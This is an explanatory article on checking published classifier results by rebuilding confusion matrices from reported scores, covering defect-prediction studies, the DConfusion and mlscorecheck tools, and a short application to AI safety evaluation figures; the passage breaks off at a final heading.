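# Checking published AI safety evaluation results by recomputing their confusion matrices

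## What is a confusion matrix, and why can a reader rebuild one from published scores?

A confusion matrix is a table of four counts that records how a yes/no classifier did on test items whose true labels are known. Familiar scores such as accuracy, precision and recall are all ratios of numbers in that table. Authors usually publish the scores without the counts. Because the scores are calculated from the same four counts, a reader can often work backwards to recover the counts and check whether the scores could have come from a single experiment.

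In the early 2010s, researchers on software defect prediction rebuilt confusion matrices from published scores to audit their own literature. The same arithmetic applies to any classifier with two possible answers, and many of the safety tests that AI developers now run have that form.

### The four counts and the scores

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 modules of a program for defects, where a module may be a file, a class or a single function, and 100 of them are defective. The positive class is what the classifier is meant to find, here defective modules, and the negative class is clean modules. A defective module is a true positive (TP) if the classifier flags it and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. A clean module is a false positive (FP) if the classifier flags it and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't.

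| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective (positive) | TP = 80 | FN = 20 | 100 |
| Clean (negative) | FP = 90 | TN = 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses these counts as the worked example in a tutorial on 22 scores. This section needs only six of them.

| Score | Definition | In the example | Value |
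|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of positive items caught, TP/(TP+FN) | 80/100 | 0.800 |
| False positive rate | Share of negative items wrongly flagged, FP/(FP+TN) | 90/900 | 0.100 |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly positive, TP/(TP+FP) | 80/170 | 0.471 |
| Accuracy | Share of all items labelled correctly, (TP+TN)/total | 890/1,000 | 0.890 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) | 160/270 | 0.593 |
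| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | Correlation between true and predicted labels | 63,000/112,690 | 0.559 |

MCC is (TP × TN − FP × FN) divided by the square root of the product of the table's row and column totals (100, 900, 170 and 830). It ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing gives a score of about 0. Medical papers tend to call recall "sensitivity" and to report specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate.

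F1 and MCC can differ widely because the formula for F1 leaves out TN. Baygin and colleagues hold TP at 90 and both FN and FP at 10, then raise TN from 0 to 10,000. F1 stays at 0.900, while MCC rises from −0.100 to 0.899. F1 also depends on which class is called positive. In another of their tables (TP 40, FN 10, FP 20, TN 930), F1 is 0.727 and MCC is 0.715. Swapping the class names without changing any predictions raises F1 to 0.984 but leaves MCC the same. An F1 score published without its positive class is therefore hard to interpret and even harder to check.

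### Why two scores are enough

If a paper reports how many positive and negative items its test set contains, a reader needs only two of the four counts in the confusion matrix to work out the others. With 100 defective modules and 900 clean ones, TP and FN must add up to 100, and FP and TN must add up to 900, so a reader who knows TP and TN can find FN and FP by subtraction. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) explains that the matrix then has two degrees of freedom, and writes 20 common scores as functions of TP and TN alone.

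When the class sizes are known, the confusion matrix has two unknowns, and each published score supplies one equation. Suppose a paper reports only a recall of 0.800 and a precision of 0.471. Recall is TP divided by the 100 actual positives, so TP is 80 and FN is 20. Precision is TP divided by the number of flagged modules, so the classifier flagged 80/0.471, or about 169.9, modules. The count must be a whole number, so it flagged 170, of which 90 were false positives. The other 810 of the 900 clean modules are the true negatives. The reader can now use the completed matrix to calculate the accuracy and MCC, which the paper did not report.

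The two scores have to be independent, meaning that neither can be calculated from the other. Accuracy and error rate do not work as a pair because they always add up to 1. F1 adds no information to precision and recall because it is computed from them, but it is still worth checking. A precision of 0.471 and a recall of 0.800 should give an F1 of about 0.593 on any test set.

A third independent score is a test. Two scores have already used up the freedom in the table, so the next one has to come out at a particular value, provided that the authors computed all three from the same table and did not round them too coarsely. Imagine a paper that describes the same 1,000 modules and gives these results:

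- recall 0.800
- false positive rate 0.100
- accuracy 0.880

One digit differs from the true values, though nothing looks wrong. The recall gives a TP of 80, and the false positive rate gives an FP of 90 and a TN of 810. With 890 correct labels out of 1,000, the accuracy would have to be 0.890, so no set of counts yields all three figures.

Any two of the three scores, however, are possible together. A recall of 0.800 and an accuracy of 0.880 fit a table with TN at 800, which makes the false positive rate 0.111. A false positive rate of 0.100 and an accuracy of 0.880 fit a table with TP at 70, which makes the recall 0.700. All three printed scores could also be correct if the test set held 200 defective modules instead of 100, because TP would then be 160, TN would be 720, and the accuracy would be exactly 0.880. The report therefore contains an error, but the arithmetic can't show whether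 it is in a score or in the description of the data.

Few readers would catch this sort of thing by eye. Baygin and colleagues construct a case with 50 positive and 150 negative items, a recall of 0.8400, a specificity of 0.9400 and an accuracy of 0.9133. The recall and the specificity mean 42 and 141 correct labels, which makes 183 out of 200, or 0.9150. The printed accuracy is off by 0.0017. (It happens to be impossible even taken alone, since accuracy on 200 items can only move in steps of 0.005.)

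If a paper doesn't report class sizes, a reader can recover at most the share of items in each cell from the scores alone, not the counts, because multiplying every count by ten leaves all six scores unchanged. The four shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. The reader therefore needs three independent scores to work out the shares and a fourth score to check them.

### Prevalence

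Prevalence is the share of test items that belong to the positive class: 0.1 in the example above, and 0.2 in the variant that rescued the odd accuracy. Recall involves only positive items, and the false positive rate only negative ones, so neither changes if the testers add more clean modules of the same sort. Precision mixes the two classes. Writing r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for prevalence,

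precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Baygin and colleagues fix recall at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.1, use 10,000 items, and vary only the prevalence. Four of their six class mixes show the pattern.

| Prevalence | Positive items | TP | FP | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.890 |
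| 0.01 | 100 | 80 | 990 | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.899 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.900 |

The classifier separates the classes equally well in every row. Eight flags in nine are correct when half the items are positive, but only 8 in 1,007 are correct when one item in a thousand is positive. High precision on an evenly split test set is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier will perform in use if positives are rare there.

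Accuracy rises slowly over the same range. It is an average of recall and specificity weighted by prevalence, π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity, so when nearly all items are negative, accuracy is close to specificity. On a test set with 1% positive items, a rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990 and a recall of zero. The formula also provides a check that needs no counts, because accuracy must lie between recall and specificity. An accuracy of 0.95 with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, another of the tutorial's constructed cases, is impossible at any prevalence.

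Precision depends on prevalence, which makes classifiers harder to compare across test sets but helps a reader check a paper. Recall, false positive rate and precision together imply a prevalence, which the reader can compare with the one the paper describes.

### What the reviewers of defect prediction wanted

Software defect prediction, or fault prediction, flags the modules of a program that are likely to contain faults, so that testers can focus their limited time on those. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a model uses measurements of the code and its history to estimate the probability that a module is defective, and a threshold turns that probability into a label, defective or clean. Defective modules are normally the minority, sometimes an extreme one. In a NASA data set called PC2, only 23 of 5,589 items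 are faulty, about 0.4%, so a model that labelled every item clean would be 99.6% accurate.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Fault Prediction Performance in Software Engineering*, by Hall, Beecham and colleagues, counted 208 fault prediction studies published between January 2000 and December 2010. The studies did not share a common performance measure. Some gave precision and recall. Others gave an error rate, or recall and the false positive rate, which they called "pd" and "pf". A few gave the area under the ROC curve, which summarizes performance over many thresholds and can't be used to recover a single confusion matrix. Very few printed the confusion matrix itself, so readers could not directly rank a model with a precision of 0.6 against one with an error rate of 0.15.

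Researchers had good reasons to report different scores. A team that builds safety-critical software will worry most about missed faults, while a team short of testers will worry about false alarms. Bowes, Hall and Gray acknowledge this in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*, but observe that researchers often reported only the scores they preferred, and that these tended to show the model at its best.

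The choice of score can change which model comes out ahead. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (Yao, 2020) gathered 4,017 comparisons between models from eight studies that reported both F1 and MCC. In 23% of the comparisons, switching from F1 to MCC reversed the result. Yao concludes that the field should stop using F1. Readers who wouldn't go that far can still use the confusion matrix counts to compute whichever score they think is right.

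Hall and colleagues therefore urged researchers to publish the raw matrix. This could not help with papers already in print, so for studies with yes/no predictions they converted the published figures into precision, recall and F1 where they could. In 2012, Bowes and colleagues set out formulas for working back to the matrix. The aim was to compare studies, and the formulas' use in finding impossible results was initially a by-product.

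### AI safety evaluations

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something harmful or could help a person do it. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, the document released with a model.

Some of these tests have two classes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, reports results for harmful prompts and for benign prompts on sensitive subjects. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), 94.67% of the responses to harmful prompts did not facilitate the harm, and the model refused 0% of the benign prompts. If harmful prompts are the positive class and withholding help counts as flagging a prompt, the first figure is a recall and the second is a false positive rate. The match is approximate because a response can be harmless without being a refusal.

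Other tests yield only a rate. In child-safety conversations that Anthropic ran under the same conditions, a simulated user tried over several turns to steer the model toward harm, and the model behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of them. That figure includes no benign conversations, so a reader can't recover false positives or true negatives from it.

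## How are the counts worked out from the scores?

In January 2007 Menzies, Greenwald and Frank published a study of defect prediction that gave two scores for each model, recall and the false positive rate. Later that year Zhang and Zhang wrote a comment on it. They combined the two scores with the prevalence of faulty modules in each data set and worked out the precision, which the study had left out. With d for prevalence (the π of the earlier formula), r for recall and f for the false positive rate, their conversion reads

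precision = 1 / (1 + (f/r) × (1 − d)/d).

This is the earlier formula for precision with its top and bottom both divided by dr.

Zhang and Zhang pointed out that a model can catch most of the faults, raise false alarms on only a small share of the clean modules, and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Russo (2014) gives an example in *A proposed method to evaluate and compare fault predictions across studies*. With a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.03, precision cannot exceed 0.5 on any data set in which 4% or fewer of the modules are faulty. On the PC2 data set, where 0.4% of the items are faulty, the same two scores would give a precision of about 0.09.

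In a 2007 reply, Menzies, Dekhtyar and two others rejected the idea that such models are useless. They argued that when clean modules far outnumber faulty ones, a tester often has to give up precision to get recall, and that many fields have a use for low-precision detectors. The conversion can't settle that disagreement, which is about how many false alarms a user will accept.

Bowes and colleagues say that Zhang and Zhang's comment motivated their method. The comment used two known scores to calculate a missing one. Bowes and colleagues' 2012 conference paper extended the idea to the full confusion matrix, and Bowes, Hall and Gray (2014) gave a longer version in *DConfusion*, which is also the name of their software tool. They applied the method to 600 models from 42 studies.

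*Factors Affecting the Performance of Trainable Models for Software Defect Prediction* (Bowes, 2013) includes comments from one of the conference's reviewers, who contrasted the method with papers that demand standard scores from everybody. The reviewer had some sympathy with those papers but found "a slight Orwellian ring" in them, and thought a method that works with people's existing habits was more likely to succeed.

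### When the paper gives the prevalence

Suppose a paper gives the prevalence d, the recall r and the precision p. The easiest way to work out the counts is to calculate each one as a share of the whole test set, then multiply by the number of items.

- TP = dr. A share d of the items is positive, and the classifier catches a share r of those.
- FN = d(1 − r), which is the rest of the positive items.
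- FP = dr(1 − p)/p. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), so for every p correct flags there are 1 − p wrong ones.
- TN = 1 − TP − FN − FP.

In the earlier example of 1,000 modules, d is 0.1, r is 0.8 and p is 80/170. The four shares are then 0.08, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.81, which match the counts of 80, 20, 90 and 810 modules in the original table.

If the paper gives the false positive rate f instead of precision, then FP = (1 − d)f and TN = (1 − d)(1 − f). If it gives the accuracy a, then TN = a − dr, because accuracy is the sum of TP and TN.

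### When the paper leaves the prevalence out

Without d, a reader needs a third score. Both main formulas start from the error rate, 1 − a, which consists of the false negatives and the false positives.

The first formula uses precision, recall and accuracy. Substituting the expressions for FN and FP gives

1 − a = d(1 − r) + dr(1 − p)/p.

Both terms on the right contain d. Over a common denominator they add up to d(p − 2pr + r)/p, and therefore

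d = p(1 − a) / (p − 2pr + r).

Catal, Diri and Ozumut reported a precision of 0.682, a recall of 0.621 and an accuracy of 0.641 in a 2007 paper, which Bowes and colleagues use as one of their worked examples. In the prevalence formula, the numerator is 0.2448 and the denominator is 0.4560, so the prevalence is 0.537. As shares of all cases, TP is then 0.3335, FN is 0.2035, FP is 0.1555 and TN is 0.3075. These shares give an F1 of 0.650 and an MCC of 0.285.

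The second formula uses the error rate e, the false positive rate f and the false negative rate m, which is 1 minus recall. The error rate is the average of the other two, weighted by the size of each class:

e = dm + (1 − d)f, so d = (e − f) / (m − f).

The prevalence is the distance from f to e as a fraction of the distance from f to m. If e is close to f, nearly all the items are negative.

Bowes and colleagues list ten sufficient combinations of three figures and add that there are more. Many are duplicates, since error rate can replace accuracy, specificity can replace the false positive rate, and the false negative rate can replace recall. Defect papers also use "Type I error" for the false positive rate and "Type II error" for the false negative rate. Without these duplicates, the useful combinations include the following.

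| Figures in the paper | First step |
|---|---|
| Prevalence, recall, false positive rate | TP = dr and FP = (1 − d)f |
| Prevalence, recall, precision | TP = dr and FP = dr(1 − p)/p |
| Prevalence, recall, accuracy | TP = dr and TN = a − dr |
| Prevalence, precision, false positive rate | FP = (1 − d)f and TP = FP × p/(1 − p) |
| Precision, recall, accuracy | d = p(1 − a)/(p − 2pr + r) |
| Recall, false positive rate, accuracy | d = (e − f)/(m − f) |
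| Precision, recall, false positive rate | d = pf/(pf + r(1 − p)) |

The last three rows use up all three scores to calculate the prevalence, d. Some impossible combinations can be detected at this point because they put d outside the range 0 to 1. For example, a recall of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.7 would require a prevalence of 2. If d is between 0 and 1, the reader still has to compare it with the data set the paper describes.

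The table omits the area under the ROC curve because the area does not determine the confusion matrix. A ROC curve plots recall (r) against the false positive rate (f) as the threshold for flagging an item moves, and each point on it has its own confusion matrix. The area summarizes the whole curve, so it does not identify the point at which the authors ran their classifier. This is true even for a classifier with only one threshold, whose curve has a single corner and an area of (1 + r − f)/2. A recall of 0.8 with a false positive rate of 0.1 gives an area of 0.85, and so does a recall of 0.9 with a false positive rate of 0.2. On the 1,000 modules, the first pair means 80 true positives and 90 false positives, and the second means 90 and 180.

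### The tool and its test

DConfusion automates the algebra. The user enters whichever scores a paper gives. The program applies every equation it has the inputs for, adds the results to the known quantities, and repeats until it can derive nothing new. Barbara Kitchenham, a software engineering researcher, double-checked the equations, according to the acknowledgements in *DConfusion*.

Published scores are often averages over several test runs, and an equation that holds exactly in each run need not hold exactly for the averages. The authors therefore ran their own experiment, which Bowes reprints, so that they would know the true confusion matrices. They trained three kinds of model on 12 NASA data sets using ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They repeated this ten times and averaged each score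 over the repetitions. They then entered the averages into the tool three at a time and compared the scores it computed with the real averages.

The largest absolute error was 0.0036. Of the 1,944 results, 14 were off by more than 1% of the score's value, all of them on MC1 and PC2, the two data sets in which fewer than 1% of the modules are faulty. For instance, a precision of 0.0296 on MC1 was recomputed as 0.0283.

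This is good evidence that averaging over repetitions does little harm. It is weaker evidence about published papers in general, because within each repetition the authors added up the counts from all ten parts before computing any score. Some software averages the scores of the ten parts instead, as Bowes and colleagues found in the code of LibSVM, a program for training one common type of classifier.

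### A case in which everything fits

In a 2005 paper, Seliya, Khoshgoftaar and Zhong reported results for a test set of 520 modules, 106 of them faulty. They gave an error rate of 0.1615, a false positive rate of 0.1304 and a false negative rate of 0.2830. The class sizes and two of the rates are enough to fill in the confusion matrix, so the third rate can be used to check the result.

The false negative rate gives 0.2830 × 106 = 29.998, or 30 missed faults, which leaves 76 true positives. The false positive rate gives 0.1304 × 414 = 53.99, or 54 false alarms, which leaves 360 true negatives.

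| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | TP = 76 | FN = 30 | 106 |
| Clean | FP = 54 | TN = 360 | 414 |
| Total | 130 | 390 | 520 |

The matrix contains 84 errors, and 84/520 is 0.1615, as published. Both products are also within 0.02 of a whole number, which would be unlikely if the rates came from a different test set. The second formula for d gives 0.0311/0.1526, or 0.204, which matches 106/520.

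The reader can now add what the paper left out. Precision is 76/130, or 0.585, F1 is 0.644 and MCC is 0.546. (The matrix for this case in the 2012 paper was slightly off, and the later version corrects it.)

### Scores for the wrong class

The best-known error found with this method was in a 2008 paper by Elish and Elish. They tested support vector machines, a type of classifier that learns a boundary between two classes, on four NASA data sets. The scores were very good, and by 2012 other papers had cited the study more than 60 times. Bowes and colleagues put the reported accuracy, precision and recall into the first formula for d.

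| Data set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Prevalence implied by the scores | Share of modules described as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cm1 | 0.9069 | 0.9066 | 1.0000 | 0.904 | 0.097 |
| pc1 | 0.9310 | 0.9353 | 0.9947 | 0.931 | 0.069 |
| kc1 | 0.8459 | 0.8495 | 0.9940 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| kc3 | 0.9328 | 0.9365 | 0.9958 | 0.937 | 0.063 |

If faulty modules were the positive class for these scores, about 90% of the modules in cm1 would have to be faulty, but the paper reports 9.7%. The last two columns add up to 1 in every row, to within rounding error, so the positive class must have been the clean modules.

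A reader can recover the scores for the faulty class by swapping TP with TN and FP with FN. On pc1, with clean modules as the positive class, the shares of all modules are TP 0.9261, FN 0.0049, FP 0.0641 and TN 0.0049. The faulty modules are FP and TN, which add up to 0.0690. The model recognized only the TN share, so its recall on faults was 0.0049 / 0.0690, or 0.071. If pc1 had the 1,107 modules that Bowes lists, the model found about five of 76 faulty modules.

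| Data set | F1, clean class | Precision, faulty class | Recall, faulty class | F1, faulty class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cm1 | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| pc1 | 0.964 | 0.500 | 0.071 | 0.124 |
| kc1 | 0.916 | 0.520 | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| kc3 | 0.965 | −0.054 | −0.003 | −0.006 |

The highest F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.124. The negative values on kc3 come from rounding. Rounding in the published scores could also shift the recalls on the faulty class by up to about three percentage points, which would still leave the result poor.

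The accuracies were unremarkable too. Labelling every module clean would have given accuracies of 0.903 on cm1, 0.931 on pc1, 0.846 on kc1 and 0.937 on kc3. The support vector machines did slightly better than that on cm1, equally well on pc1 and kc1, and slightly worse on kc3.

Bowes and colleagues had other reasons to believe their reading. Several researchers had reported trouble reproducing the high scores. De Carvalho and colleagues had used the same settings for their support vector machines in papers of 2008 and 2010. They published results for both classes, which resembled the recomputed values. A preprint of the 2012 paper mentions several unanswered emails to Elish and Elish. By the final version, which Bowes reprints, Elish and Elish had confirmed that their scores were for the non-faulty class.

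This mistake was detectable because the data sets were so lopsided. Swapping the classes changes a prevalence of d to 1 − d, and a value of 0.90 is easy to notice when the paper describes 0.10. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and clean modules, the implied prevalence would be 0.5 whichever class the authors scored, so the swap would have gone unnoticed.

### Misprints and private definitions

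A failed reconstruction does not show what went wrong, so Bowes and colleagues often had to ask the papers' authors. When the equations did not work for a 2010 paper by Wang and Li, they emailed Wang and Li, who confirmed that a typographical error in the final draft gave false alarms instead of false positives. The two terms are easy to confuse because "probability of false alarm" is another name for the false positive rate, while false positives are a count.

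The figures in two other papers made sense only under the authors' own definitions. Zhou and Leung (2006) used a non-standard definition of precision, and Pai and Dugan (2007) used non-standard definitions of sensitivity and specificity. Both sets of authors confirmed this by email. Their papers stated the definitions, usually as formulas, so these were not errors in the ordinary sense. But a reader who compared the precision in Zhou and Leung with the precision in another paper would have been comparing two different quantities.

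Some mismatches stayed unexplained. In a few studies, the prevalence implied by the scores differed from the stated prevalence, and sometimes it varied between experiments on supposedly the same data set. Bowes and colleagues suspected that some learning algorithms had handled the data differently from others, and that some authors had cleaned or filtered their data without saying so. If so, every printed score may be right for the data the authors used.

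The authors found these individual cases while trying to compare models. The 2012 paper says "some" of the studies had impossible results but gives no count, so it does not show how common such errors were.

### Where the formulas break down

Several of the formulas divide by a difference that can be close to zero. The formula d = (e − f)/(m − f) has this problem when a classifier makes mistakes at about the same rate in both classes. If m and f are equal, the error rate equals both of them at any prevalence, so the three scores contain no information about d. Rounding adds to the problem, because two different rates can be identical once rounded.

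A 2004 study by Khoshgoftaar and Seliya comes close to this. It reported an error rate of 0.3127, a false positive rate of 0.3134 and a false negative rate of 0.2826. The formula gives −0.0007/−0.0308, or a prevalence of 0.023. But the error rate and false positive rate are so close that rounding in the three reported figures matters, and the prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.019 to 0.026. In such a case, the class sizes are a much better starting point if a reader can find them.

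Precision values of zero and 0.5 also cause problems. If a classifier flags some items and every flag is wrong, recall and precision are both zero however many false alarms there were. The expression dr(1 − p)/p then becomes zero divided by zero, so FP has to be worked out from another score. If precision is exactly 0.5, there is one wrong flag for every correct one, so accuracy is 1 − d, the same as if the classifier had flagged nothing. This is true however many items it flags, so a paper that reports only prevalence, precision and accuracy doesn't give enough information to determine the counts.

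The recomputed counts can also be negative. On kc3, the scores from Elish and Elish gave a TN of −0.0002 as a share of all modules, which is impossible and led to the negative precision and recall in the table. Bowes and colleagues attributed this to rounding and to variation between test runs, and rounding alone is enough to explain it. An accuracy of 0.93282, which rounds to the published 0.9328, gives a TN slightly above zero. The formula magnifies a small change in accuracy about fifteen times here, because p − 2pr + r is only 0.067. Clean modules are the positive class, so TN represents the faulty modules that the model recognized, and the model probably found few or none of the faults in kc3.

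## How can a check allow for rounding and averaging?

The negative count on kc3 came from treating rounded scores as exact. Fazekas and Kovács avoid this with a test that goes through the possible counts and checks whether any of them would give the scores as printed.

Kovács and Fazekas also released the test as a free Python package, *mlscorecheck*. In their 2023 paper of the same name, they list three things a user has to supply: the scores, the amount by which rounding could have changed them, and a description of the experiment. Ten of the package's 17 test functions are for yes/no classifiers. The others are for classifiers with more than two classes and for models that predict a number.

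### Scores as intervals

If authors round a score to four decimals, its true value lies within 0.00005 of the printed one. If they may have cut off the remaining digits or always rounded up, the true value lies within 0.0001. mlscorecheck's *Preliminaries* gives both allowances, with the second as the more cautious choice. The wider allowance accepts more tables, which makes false alarms less likely but missed errors more likely.

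Write ε for the allowance, P for the number of positive items and N for the number of negative ones. The scores are consistent with the test set if there is at least one pair of whole numbers, TP from 0 to P and TN from 0 to N, for which every published score s satisfies

printed value − ε ≤ s(TP, TN) ≤ printed value + ε.

Here s(TP, TN) is the usual formula for the score, with P − TP in place of FN and N − TN in place of FP. If no single pair (TP, TN) satisfies all the inequalities, the scores are inconsistent with the test set.

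The number of decimals reported greatly affects how many confusion matrices fit the scores. Baygin and colleagues consider a test set of 100 positive and 900 negative items, with a recall of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.89. Nine matrices fit these scores, all with a TP of 80 and with TNs from 806 to 814. With scores of 0.8000, 0.9000 and 0.8900, only a TN of 810 would fit.

Adding decimals to a published figure can make a correct result fail the check. A classifier that catches 25 of 30 positive items has a recall of 0.8333, which a paper may report as 0.833. If a reader enters this as 0.8330 and allows only for rounding at the fourth decimal place, the check will wrongly flag an error.

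### Searching the possible tables

The simplest way to run the test is to try every pair. With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives there are 101 × 1,001 pairs, or about 100,000, which a computer can check quickly. Fazekas and Kovács consider this workable for test sets of up to about 10,000 items. Larger sets take much longer, since a million items split evenly between the classes would give about 250 billion pairs.

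Their faster version steps through only one of the two counts and solves for the other. Suppose a test set has 40 positive and 70 negative items, and the accuracy is 0.927 with an allowance of 0.001. The number of correct labels is the accuracy times 110, so

TN = 110 × accuracy − TP.

If TP is 30, TN must be between 71.86 and 72.08. The only whole number in that range is 72, but there are only 70 negative items, so TP cannot be 30. If TP is 32, the range is 69.86 to 70.08, so TN can be 70. TP values from 32 to 40 give nine possible tables, each with 102 correct labels.

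Each additional score gives a range for TN at each value of TP. The program keeps a value of TP only if all the ranges contain the same whole number between 0 and N. For MCC and a few other scores, the equation is quadratic and can have two solutions, so there may be two ranges.

The program can step through either count and get the same answer, so it uses the one from the smaller class. The work then grows in proportion to the size of that class, which makes test sets with millions of items manageable. As mlscorecheck's *The main interface* explains, the package returns the number of pairs that fit along with the verdict, so readers can easily tell a result that fits a single table from one that fits hundreds.

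### An example by hand

Kovács and Fazekas illustrate the package with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of exactly 0.8100 and an F1 of 0.4894. They give all three scores to four decimals and use an allowance of 0.0001.

| Score | Interval | What the interval requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.8099 to 0.8101 | TP between 80.99 and 81.01, so TP = 81 |
| Accuracy | 0.8463 to 0.8465 | TP + TN between 930.93 and 931.15, so TN = 931 − 81 = 850 |
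| F1 | 0.4893 to 0.4895 | With TP = 81, TN between 849.91 and 850.05, so TN = 850 |

For the last row, a TP of 81 and an FN of 19 give an F1 of 162/(181 + FP). Solving for FP gives 162/F1 − 181, which lies between 149.95 and 150.09. FP must be a whole number, so it is 150, and subtracting it from 1,000 gives TN. All three scores therefore fit one table, with TP 81, FN 19, FP 150 and TN 850.

If the reported accuracy were 0.8474 instead, the number of correct labels would have to lie between 932.03 and 932.25, a range that contains no whole number. On 1,100 items, each additional correct label raises accuracy by about 0.0009, from 0.8473 for 932 correct labels to 0.8482 for 933. An accuracy of 0.8474 is therefore impossible, whatever the other scores are.

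An accuracy of 0.8473 would be possible on its own, but it would not fit the other scores. It would make TN 851 and F1 162/330, or 0.4909, instead of 0.4894.

Kovács and Fazekas also keep the original three scores and set the number of positive items to 110. A recall of 0.81 would then require between 89.09 and 89.11 true positives, so the test fails again. This time the scores are right, and the error is in the description of the test set.

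### Pooled and averaged scores

So far, all the scores have come from one table, but cross-validation produces a table for each part of the data, or fold. A pooled score is computed from counts added up over all the folds. An averaged score is the mean of the scores computed on each fold. Authors face the same choice when they combine results from several runs or data sets.

Fazekas and Kovács compare the two on a constructed example with five folds.

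| Fold | Positives | Negatives | TP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 201 | 78 | 189 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 65 | 191 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 81 | 160 |
| 4 | 101 | 200 | 75 | 164 |
| 5 | 101 | 200 | 72 | 171 |
| Total | 502 | 1,001 | 371 | 875 |

| Score | Pooled | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8290 | 0.8290 |
| Recall | 0.7390 | 0.7391 |
| Specificity | 0.8741 | 0.8741 |
| Precision | 0.7465 | 0.7606 |
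| F1 | 0.7427 | 0.7443 |
| MCC | 0.6147 | 0.6215 |

Pooled scores need no new test, because adding up the folds produces an ordinary confusion matrix with 502 positive and 1,001 negative items, which the reader can search as before. How the items were distributed over the folds makes no difference. If the pooled scores cover three repeats of the whole cross-validation, the reader multiplies both class sizes by three.

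The averages in the first three rows are almost the same as the pooled scores because the folds have nearly the same size and class mix. Precision differs more because its denominator is the number of flagged items, which varies from 74 in fold 2 to 121 in fold 3. Averaging gives every fold the same weight, while pooling gives more weight to folds with more flags, and fold 3 has both the most flags and the lowest precision (0.669).

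A difference of 0.014 in precision can cause a false alarm, even though it might not matter to someone choosing a classifier. Suppose a reader tests the averaged recall and precision as if they were pooled. The recall still gives 371 true positives, and the precision of 0.7606 then requires between 487.71 and 487.84 flagged items. No whole number lies in that range, so the check fails even though every figure is correct.

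Averaging shows how much the scores vary between folds, while pooling avoids undefined scores in folds with very few positive items. Fazekas and Kovács find no consensus on which is better, and warn against assuming either one when a paper doesn't specify the method.

### Why averaged scores need integer programming

When scores are averaged across folds, each fold has its own unknown TP and TN, so five folds have ten unknowns. Fazekas and Kovács calculate that even if each fold held only about ten positive and ten negative items, there would be roughly 10 billion combinations to try.

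They turn instead to integer linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether any whole numbers satisfy a list of linear inequalities. In a linear inequality, each unknown may only be multiplied by a known number and added to the others. An averaged recall R over five folds fits this pattern:

R − ε ≤ (TP₁/P₁ + TP₂/P₂ + TP₃/P₃ + TP₄/P₄ + TP₅/P₅)/5 ≤ R + ε.

The numbers of positive items, P₁ to P₅, come from the experiment's description, so only the true positives are unknown. Specificity has the same form, with the true negatives divided by the number of negative items in each fold. Accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the size of the fold, and balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity.

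The test for averaged scores covers only accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy. Precision is excluded because its denominator, TP + FP, depends on the unknown counts, which makes the problem non-linear. F1 and MCC are excluded for the same reason. Non-linear problems of this kind have no efficient exact method in general, and an approximate method's failure to find a solution would not show that none exists.

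In the five-fold example, the solver finds that an averaged accuracy of 0.8290, recall of 0.7391 and specificity of 0.8741 are possible together. If the accuracy is 0.8280 instead, it finds no solution. This is because about a third of the items in every fold are positive, so the accuracy has to be close to a third of the recall plus two thirds of the specificity, which is 0.8291. Small differences between the folds allow some variation, but no distribution of errors can bring the averaged accuracy below about 0.8283.

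Authors sometimes also report the lowest and highest scores across the folds. The reader can add these as further inequalities, which makes the test stricter.

This test uses only four scores, so the package ignores an F1 if a user enters one, as an example in mlscorecheck's *Binary classification* shows. If a paper reports only averaged precision, recall and F1, the test can therefore check only the recall, which is seldom enough to expose an error.

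### When the paper does not describe the folds

The inequalities require the number of positive and negative items in each fold, and few papers report these numbers. The reader can often work them out if the evaluation used stratified cross-validation, which gives every fold nearly the same class mix. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, stratified folds differ by at most one item in each class. With 30 positive items, 300 negative items and five folds, every fold must therefore hold 6 positive and 60 negative items.

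If the paper doesn't mention stratification, the program lists every possible make-up of the folds and tests each one. Fazekas and Kovács count 673 possibilities for this data set, including one in which the folds hold 1, 2, 6, 9 and 12 positive items. They require at least two folds to contain items of each class, so that every training set has both. If the paper reports recall, the list shrinks to 377, because recall is undefined in a fold without positive items.

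The scores are inconsistent only if every make-up on the list fails. The program stops as soon as it finds one that fits. The list grows quickly with the size of the smaller class, and mlscorecheck's documentation recommends this method only when that class has no more than a couple of dozen items.

A reader who doesn't know whether the scores are pooled or averaged can run both tests. With several data sets, authors usually pool everything, average everything, or pool the folds within each data set and then average over the data sets, so there are three tests to run. In either case, the reader should call the scores inconsistent only if they fail every test.

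### Why a correct F1 can look wrong

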